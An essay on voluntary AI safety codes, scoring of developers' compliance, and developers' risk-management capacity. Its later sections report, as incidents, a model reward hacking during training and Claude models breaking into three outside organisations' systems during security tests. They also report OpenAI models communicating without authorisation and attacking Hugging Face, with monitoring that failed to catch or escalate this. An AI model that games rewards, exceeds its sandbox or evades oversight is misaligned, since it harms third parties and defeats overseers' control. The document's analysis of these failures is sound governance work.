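# What voluntary AI codes need in order to work: capable developers, trust, information sharing and monitoring

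## What voluntary AI codes ask for and why they need outside support

A voluntary AI code is a published set of commitments that an organisation chooses to accept and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023 governments have agreed several such codes with advanced AI developers (organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models). A developer that accepts a code (a signatory) typically promises to look for dangers in its models, tell other developers and governments what it learns about them, and publish some account of what it has done.

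Voluntary codes are much older than AI. The OECD's *Private Initiatives for Corporate Responsibility* (2001) reports that most large multinationals based in OECD member countries had joined voluntary initiatives, with codes covering matters such as labour relations and environmental management. Trade associations have gone further and imposed environmental codes on their members. Jennifer Nash observes that they have done so only in industries that citizens and governments think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. One such code is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in 1989. It is useful for judging AI codes because researchers have been able to compare its members' promises with years of pollution data.

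### Codes, laws, standards and company policies

A voluntary code applies only to organisations that accept it, while a law applies whether or not they agree, and an authority can punish a breach. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, says it does not draft, approve or enforce the voluntary codes that industries write for themselves, whereas legislation backs the codes that Australian law prescribes.

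A signatory that breaks a voluntary code can still face penalties under consumer, tort or contract law, but somebody has to prove the breach first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a company which breaks a public promise may have to answer to the US Federal Trade Commission, whose Section 5 powers cover unfair and deceptive practices. According to the Penn Program on Regulation (2022), a voluntary code or standard can also determine what counts as reasonable care in a product liability case, and businesses commonly write one into contracts to define the performance required.

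A technical standard describes a method that anyone can use to do or measure something. Standards bodies draft it by a set procedure, and in the United States the standards institute ANSI has rules meant to keep that procedure fair. Using a standard is often voluntary too, but a code records who has promised what. Codes can fill in where standards do not yet exist. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the EU's code fills this role until European standards come into effect.

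Developers also write their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, treat these policies as separate from both legal duties and outside commitments. They judged that the companies promised considerably more detail about their models' capabilities in these policies than any law or code then called for. But developers revise such commitments unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. Under a code, the company has at least made its promise to a second party, in a text that others have seen.

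### The main codes since 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. The archived fact sheet, AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists them. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks;
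- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders report vulnerabilities, that is, flaws in a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit;
- mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- research societal risks;
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most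 advanced model.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October 2023 and lists 11 actions. It has no fixed list of signatories, and any organisation may endorse it, including universities and public bodies. Inflection AI was an early developer to do so publicly, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. The closest thing to a list of adherents is the group that had pledged by February 2025 to complete a questionnaire on the code. According to the OECD's *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), the group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies.

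In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a third set of commitments. Sixteen organisations accepted them at first, from a wider range of countries than before. They included the big American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than its predecessors in that signatories must say in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this by the next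 summit, in France.

| | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Internal and external adversarial testing; safeguards for model weights | Testing at several points in a system's life; written risk policies; staff training | Risk thresholds set in advance; explicit steps to follow if a model reaches them |
| Sharing information | Safety practices and attempts to get round safeguards, with industry, government, civil society and academia | Evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities, security risks and incidents, with other developers and authorities | Details too sensitive to publish, with "trusted actors" such as the home government |
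| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of each significant new model | Transparency reports on significant new releases, including test results | The safety framework, and how the developer is carrying it out |

These commitments come with important qualifications. Under the Hiroshima code, organisations share information "as appropriate" and in ways that safeguard intellectual property. The Seoul text lets signatories withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would expose sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Pistillo and Stix found that neither the White House nor the Hiroshima text required developers to share what they knew about dangerous capabilities before deployment, when a warning would be most useful.

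The EU code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is closer to law, because a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a transparency chapter with a standard form for documenting a model, a copyright chapter, and a safety and security chapter on managing the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signatories tell the Commission's AI Office how they apply the code. The Office monitors their adherence and chairs a taskforce where they meet. They may withdraw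 at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was one of three more texts that governments and companies produced in late 2026. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies choose their own auditors, and the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

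Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere joined Canada, France and several smaller states in November's Paris call for AI safety and security, while the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta stayed out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Its signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. The Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to human-centred development, followed in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference charity, drafted them, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

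### Why a code depends on things outside it

Developers have thus made many of the same promises several times, but there is a fairly simple argument that a code cannot change what they do by itself.

Voluntary AI codes need outside support partly because they carry no penalty for breaking them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that the commitments announced by the White House did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues regard this as a design flaw, since companies made public promises and nobody created a mechanism to follow them up.

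A developer that keeps a burdensome commitment must therefore have some other reason, and four are plausible. It may believe that the commitment is right. It may value its reputation with customers, staff and investors. It may expect its rivals to keep the same commitment, so that it loses no ground. Or it may fear that broken promises will bring regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a similar list for industry self-regulation, tracing enforcement to reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. Contract adds to the four reasons above, though the penalty then comes from the contract rather than the code. A company that was already doing what the code describes can keep its commitment without changing anything, so Wang and colleagues want signatories to say what they did differently because they signed.

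A developer that is committed to a code must also be able to comply with it, which takes trained testers, secure servers and managers with the authority to delay a launch. These are part of its risk-management capacity: the staff, procedures, authority and tools with which it finds, judges, reduces and records risks. Some commitments also require more than any single company can do alone, and Wang and colleagues warn that well-intentioned firms may struggle where compliance means reorganising a supply chain. Existing codes reflect these limits. Under the Seoul commitments, developers must keep investing in their ability to assess risk and must assign "sufficient resources" to the work. The European Commission accepts that signatories may need time to put the EU code fully into practice, for example in cybersecurity, and says that it will treat those who fall short at first as acting in good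 faith.

Reputation, expectations about rivals and fear of regulation can influence a developer only if other people can see what it does. Customers cannot punish a breach they have not heard of, and a legislature will not respond to one. A rival that cannot observe restraint has little reason to match it. Economists have studied the resulting problems in other industries. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. In a voluntary code, adverse selection would mean that firms with poor records sign up to benefit from the other signatories' reputation. Moral hazard would mean that signatories make less effort once they have the credit for signing. Free riding would mean that firms outside the code benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Adverse selection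 and moral hazard in particular get worse when outsiders cannot tell one signatory's conduct from another's.

Publishing a statement is not enough to show that a developer is following a code. *Beyond Training* observes that some technical ways of attesting to a developer's conduct mean little unless a trusted third party certifies them, and that pure self-regulation has no such party. Outsiders need monitoring infrastructure: questionnaires, databases, staff, access for testing and sometimes legal powers. Developers also need institutional trust in one another, which is a willingness to rely on another organisation because its rules, record and incentives make its conduct predictable. They need this trust most when a commitment requires them to tell a competitor about a flaw in their own product.

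Fear of regulation also depends on the government looking likely to regulate. When the White House presented its voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, it promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order, but his successor's administration rescinded it. The commitments still stand, but with less threat of regulation to support them.

### When a self-interested developer keeps its word

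A developer's incentive to keep a commitment depends on both visibility and consequences. Suppose that breaking it saves the developer an amount *g*, for instance by skipping several weeks of testing. Outsiders notice with probability *p*, which then costs the developer *L* through lost business, lost goodwill or tighter rules. The expected loss is *pL*, so a purely self-interested developer keeps the commitment only if *pL* exceeds *g*.

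If a developer gains *g* = 20 by breaking its word and loses *L* = 100 if discovered, the chance of discovery *p* must exceed 0.2 to deter it. If *p* is only 0.1, the expected loss is 10 and the developer gains a net 10 by breaking its word. Better monitoring that raised *p* to 0.3 would reverse the decision, as would a loss above 200 with *p* still at 0.1.

"Noticing" also requires outsiders both to learn what the developer did and to agree that it broke the commitment. If each has a probability of 0.4, and the two are independent, *p* is only 0.16 and the developer defects. Vague wording makes that agreement less likely, and Wang and colleagues found that the White House text was often vague about what would satisfy it.

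The numbers are invented, and the model is incomplete. It omits conviction, which would give developers another reason to keep a promise and so lower the *p* required. It also omits developers that are unable to keep a commitment, for whom a larger *L* has no useful effect. It treats *g* as fixed, although skipping a month of testing is worth more when competitors skip it too. Finally, it assumes that outsiders never accuse an honest developer. If they do so with probability *q*, an honest developer loses *qL* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*. If *q* is 0.1, *p* must exceed 0.3, so careless monitoring can weaken the incentive to keep commitments.

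The evidence conflicts most with the assumption that the loss falls on whoever caused it. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes research by Andrew King and colleagues on accidents in the chemical industry. In the days after each accident, share prices dropped at companies with related operations, no matter who was at fault. If the 100 is a loss to the whole industry and the developer at fault bears 40 of it, the required chance of discovery rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If that developer bears less than 20, no amount of monitoring will make a selfish developer keep its word.

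### Two objections

Even a sincere developer needs outside monitoring. It can keep a promise in private, and Wang and colleagues note that missing public evidence does not prove a breach. But a sincere developer may lack the capacity to keep its promises, and it can be wrong about how well its own safeguards work. Its rivals also cannot tell it from an insincere one, so it may end up being the only one to exercise restraint. It therefore has its own reasons to want monitoring, at least of its competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises another problem that good faith does not solve, which is that the people affected by a developer's decision to release a model have no means of contesting it.

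The opposite complaint is that monitoring achieves nothing without consequences. It disputes the premise about visibility, and amounts to saying that *L* in the calculation above is close to zero. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, made this complaint about the Paris call in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, arguing that such agreements never work without enforcement and someone to follow up. Events in 2024 support him. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that when the responsible department was asked whether voluntary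 commitments were enough given this public lapse, it replied that the new Seoul agreements, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves".

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, points the same way, though less clearly than critics of self-regulation sometimes suppose. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether such a programme improves conduct or falls victim to opportunism, and its findings highlighted the opportunism. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox studied 1,500 chemical companies and found that members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and product type. Yet the programme in those years lacked both independent certification and penalties, so its record cannot show which of the two gaps did the harm. In Tuck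 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes tend to have both impartial checks and outside pressure, whether from campaigners or from the threat of regulation. He adds that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, two academics had some effect by using pollution data, without any power to punish. The criticism of Responsible Care defeats the idea that visibility is enough, but not the weaker claim that the dependence argument needs, which is that nobody outside a company can impose consequences for conduct they cannot see.

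## Turning commitments into points that can be checked

Outsiders can agree that a developer broke a commitment only if they know what keeping it required. A checkable commitment specifies who must act, what they must do, what the action applies to, the deadline, and what evidence would show whether they did it. The White House text does not specify that evidence, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before scoring the signatories.

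### Splitting one promise into four

The White House commitment on information sharing is vague. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, with one another and with governments, about trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards, which, according to the text, "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks. The commitment has no deadline, and a company that had held a single meeting about a future exchange could say it was working toward one.

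Wang and colleagues split this commitment into four indicators, each of which a company either satisfies or does not.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with other companies | Passing on non-public information about risks, capabilities or attacks on safeguards, mainly to improve safety; commercial partnerships do not count | 9 |
| Shares with government | The same, through a lasting channel that the company uses on its own initiative; testifying to the Senate does not count | 2 |
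| Belongs to a forum | Joining or founding a body that develops safety standards and good practice | 16 |
| The forum shares risks | The forum handles sensitive information, and limits who can join and what they do with it | 7 |

The number of companies that passed each point on information sharing ranged from 2 to 16, which a single verdict would have hidden. Every signatory passed the point on forums because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up by the American standards agency NIST. Membership did not satisfy the point on sharing risks, because it was unclear whether members exchanged sensitive information there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, passed the point on sharing with government.

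Even these indicators don't directly measure what companies do. Nine companies met the indicator for sharing information with other companies, most of them by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Membership shows that a channel for sharing exists, but not that anyone has used it.

A stricter (invented) indicator might read: "Within 30 days of confirming a way around the safeguards on its most capable released model, the developer sends a technical description to the other members of its forum." The evidence would be dated receipts from the forum and the developer's log of confirmed flaws. Both are needed because, without the log, nobody could tell whether a developer that sent no reports had found no flaws or had withheld them.

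### Scoring the 16 signatories

Wang and colleagues did this for all eight commitments, which gave them 30 indicators, two to seven for each commitment. They then collected what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, including research papers, safety policies and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

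Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and some to differences in how much detail companies published.

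OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average differs between versions of the study, whose abstracts give 52%, 53% or 54%. The latest full text, in the October 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The scores in the published table add up to 256 of a possible 480 points, which is 53.3%.

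Protecting model weights was the weakest area. The abstract reports an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9%. The figures differ because of Palantir. Wang and colleagues did not believe that it develops frontier models, so their score table gives it full marks for weight security by default, whereas the abstract's figures count it as a zero. The table therefore shows ten companies at zero. Excluding Palantir, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two out of three points each.

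The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap may be weak evidence about whether signing changed anything.

Early signing is also hard to separate from membership of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's six members at the time took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else, and all six had signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, which is weak evidence that membership matters more, since it is only one company. Part of the members' lead comes from two information-sharing points they earned for membership itself. Without those two indicators, the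 gap would narrow from 34 percentage points to about 30. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, also found similar scores among five Forum members, but no evidence that the Forum coordinates what they disclose.

### When an indicator changes the promise

Turning a promise into indicators can make it stricter. The White House commitment on outside reporting lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in their models, or include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Adobe scored only 50% for extending its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, although the text requires just one of the two. The average score for this commitment was 34.4%, but eight of the 16 companies satisfied at least one indicator,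 so on a literal reading half of them had shown that they kept the promise.

The fourth information-sharing indicator has a similar problem. It requires a forum to exchange sensitive information about risks, but the original text says only that a forum "can" do so. Both requirements are sensible, and a future code might well include them, but they are less suitable for judging whether a company kept its commitments in 2023.

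Scoring can also be too generous. Marking AI-generated content scored highest of the commitments, at 92.2%, but half the companies received full marks even though they made no models that generate images or audio. Those marks account for 32 of the 256 points in the study. Excluding the indicators as not applicable to those companies would lower the overall average to 50%.

### What a disclosure score measures

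A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence in the company's own documents. Suppose a company keeps its weights on isolated servers, restricts access to the dozen engineers who need it and watches for theft by insiders, but publishes nothing about this for fear of helping thieves. It would score zero out of three on the indicators for weight security. Another company would score three out of three if it published a policy describing all three measures, even if it then left former employees' accounts open and ignored its own alarms.

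The real scores contain milder versions of both. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It earned no point for them because it did not say whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps.

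OpenAI, the top scorer, earned its point for internal red-teaming with the system card for its o1 model. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The study excluded press reports, so these allegations could not affect OpenAI's score.

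Wang and colleagues accept that the companies promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, which covers seven of the 30 indicators. For those seven, the promise is one defence of scoring companies on what they disclose, since a company that publishes nothing has broken it, except where publishing a safety result would be irresponsible. The companies averaged 64% on these indicators, and only five companies published evaluations of severe dangers such as chemical or biological weapons.

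For the other 23 indicators, the researchers argue that the companies made their promises in public, have spoken in favour of transparency, and could probably reveal more without harming themselves. They concede that complete openness about weight security could weaken that security, but at least one company satisfied each indicator in that area, which suggests that others could say more. These are good reasons to want disclosure, but a low score on these indicators justifies only asking the company what it does.

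Some reviewers have asked companies directly what they have done. The Brennan Center (2025) wrote to technology companies asking what specific actions they had taken on the White House commitments, with links to supporting material. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a company survey alongside public information in its safety index. Seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, but only five of the nine answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A survey can therefore help a careful company that has published little, if it answers, but it still relies on what companies say about themselves.

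Cooperation may also affect rankings. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models for the 2025 transparency index, and the index team had to prepare reports for the other six. IBM, one of the seven, scored 95 out of 100. In the White House study, it had scored 53.3%, behind six other companies. The two studies used different indicators and took place about a year apart, so IBM's higher score does not show that it became a safer developer.

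Other assessments, such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), score what companies promise in their safety policies. For openness about test results, it gives Anthropic 77% for committing to share them with several audiences, including government and the public. Google DeepMind gets 43% for "aiming" to inform government if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety. A company could score well by writing a strong policy, even if it never followed it.

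Anyone judging a code should record separately what a company promised, what it says it did and what someone else has confirmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does something similar for countries, with separate indicators for whether a country's developers sign safety commitments, whether they report publicly on carrying them out, and whether an authority has supervised, verified or acted on disclosure duties since 2024.

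### Precise or broad wording

Arguments about compliance are more productive where the White House text is precise. For example, it lists self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something companies should test for. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The two sides were clearly disagreeing about whether this substitute was good enough, and Meta's test records would show what it had done.

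The same text also commits companies to "protecting children". As Wang and colleagues point out, that could mean stopping a model from generating abuse imagery or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Nearly any large company can point to something it has done under such a heading and claim success. The advantage of broad wording is that a promise to protect children will still make sense when today's models are obsolete.

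Precise wording goes out of date faster. The White House had changed its July 2023 threshold by September. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added indicators to keep up with the industry and made several others stricter. The average score fell from 58 to 40 that year. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the stricter test and the new companies included make it hard to say by how much.

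A company can also satisfy a precise requirement without doing much. Joining a forum is easy to check, for example, and all 16 signatories had done it. Stein-Perlman argued that a bug bounty programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply with the White House text. Transformer reported that the programmes run by Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment could list jailbreaks among the problems covered, but somebody would then have to keep that list up to date.

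Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the main text readable and putting the detailed criteria in an appendix or supporting document. That seems the best arrangement because the criteria can then change without reopening the whole agreement. Each edition should carry a date, and when the criteria change, assessors should score companies once on both the old and new versions. Otherwise they cannot separate a change in the companies' behaviour from a change in the test.

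The appendix should also reflect what each company does. A promise to guard model weights means little from a company that trains no models. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse were better tailored, with different obligations for Meta and Microsoft because they run different kinds of platform.

Developers will want a say in drafting these criteria. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley complained to Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Developers should be consulted, since they know which tests are feasible and which ones a model can pass without being safe. But if they also have the final say, they can remove any test they expect to fail.

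## Building the developer's own capacity to manage risk

A developer that accepts precise criteria still needs staff and systems to meet them. The work involves eight functions, most of which depend on earlier ones. For example, testers cannot look for a danger that nobody has identified, and a manager cannot halt a release over a test result they never received.

A company can describe all eight in a policy without doing any of them, so the last column of this table lists evidence that would be hard to produce without doing the work.

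| Function | What the developer does | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Lists the ways its models could cause harm | Dated changes to the list after a test or incident revealed something new |
| Set capability thresholds | Decides in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards or a halt | A threshold that predates the test, and a record of what changed when a model reached it |
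| Test | Measures each model against the thresholds | Full results for the version released, with the time and tools the testers had |
| Secure models and test environments | Restricts access to model weights and isolates models under test | Results of attempts to break in and out |
| Log | Records what systems do and reviews the records | The time between an event and its discovery; planted events that reviewers caught |
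| Give someone authority to stop | Names a person who can halt training or a release | An actual delay, with the reason and the conditions for resuming |
| Escalate to the board | Passes serious findings upwards | Minutes showing what directors received, when, and what they decided |
| Audit internally | Has staff from outside the responsible team check the other seven | Faults found, and the dates of repairs |

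### Thresholds, stops and escalation

A capability threshold only works if testers find out what the model can really do. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model can complete 20 of 40 hacking tasks. Testers get two days with the model, and it completes 18, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. With two more weeks and better tools, the testers might have got it to complete 23, which would have put it over the threshold. The developer could reduce this risk by adding safeguards at 15 tasks instead of 20, which leaves a margin for abilities the testers missed.

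The best evidence that developers can stop work is that some have done so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, gives several examples. In February the company discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It then paused the riskier environments for several weeks after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks amid similar concerns.

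These pauses delayed both companies' work, which makes them better evidence than a sentence in a policy. They are weaker evidence about releases, because holding back a finished product also means losing sales. Anthropic's account leaves out who made each decision and whether anyone with commercial responsibilities argued against it.

A warning must also reach someone with the authority to act on it. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cited OpenAI's report on its models' July attack on the company Hugging Face. According to the letter, in late May an internal team at OpenAI had seen the models communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the significance of this. A list of alerts would have made OpenAI look well prepared, because the monitoring had worked. To find the failure, an assessor would have had to follow an alert upwards to see who received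 it and how quickly.

An internal audit should find faults. If it never does, either the company is exceptionally good or the audit was not thorough. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, and reinstated those environments only after repairing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The company's own training and monitoring teams did much of this work, so it was not an independent audit, but it did produce uncomfortable results.

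### What developers report about themselves

Developers describe their own versions of these functions in the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20 of the early reports. According to the OECD (2025), the organisations covered included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as advisory firms and research institutions.

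Most of the eight functions appear in the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Organisations that build highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies described secure testing environments, gradual releases, real-time monitoring and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They also described dedicated teams, board-level oversight and plans for responding to incidents. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports, adds that some organisations used outside audits or expert panels to check their practices. Neither summary discusses who could stop a release, although this is arguably the most important function when safety conflicts with revenue.

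It is hard to know how much of this happens in practice. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 reports and found most of the answers too general to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures they had implemented from those they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some developers of the most powerful models relied heavily on their published policies and were vague about how those policies operate, even though they had the staff to say more. The answers were this general partly because the questionnaire often asked only whether an organisation did something. The OECD also does not check the substance of the answers, as its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes clear.

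Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports would be more informative if they explained who decides in high-risk situations, how staff escalate concerns, and whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure. A company could explain these things without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026. The new version combines tick-boxes with written explanations and includes questions about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases, often with little human involvement. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September that year, and OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.

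| Practice reported | Organisations, of the 26 with agents |
|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying risks from agents | 20 (77%) |
| An account of how risk management covers agents throughout a system's life | 16 (62%) |
| Assessment of the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections | 8 (31%) |

The shortage of whole-system assessments matters because an agent's danger depends on what it can access. A model that misreads an invoice does little harm if it can only write a summary for an accountant. If the same model can make payments, the money may be gone before anyone notices the mistake. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Some of the other 18 organisations may well assess whole systems without having described it, but the questionnaire asked directly about the risks of agents, and most of them described no such assessment.

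### Independent ratings of safety frameworks

Outside raters have had better access to developers' policies than to their practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, whose 2025 assessment compared companies' promises to share test results, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria came from established risk management in safety-critical industries and covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

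Overall scores were low, from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so even the weakest company could improve a good deal by copying its competitors. The frameworks generally set no numerical limits on acceptable risk and no capability thresholds at which the company would pause development.

A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one, because a company can score well without following its own policy. Managers in a company with thousands of employees are unlikely to pause development consistently without written criteria for when to do so. A developer with extensive policies and plenty of staff can still lack capacity in a particular area, as Anthropic did in 2026.

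### What Anthropic did not notice

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

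Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened, and Casar's letter points out that the earliest, in April, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had examined more than 141,000 test runs.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, the records of what a model thought and did. It found them in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater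 severity.

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous jobs, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

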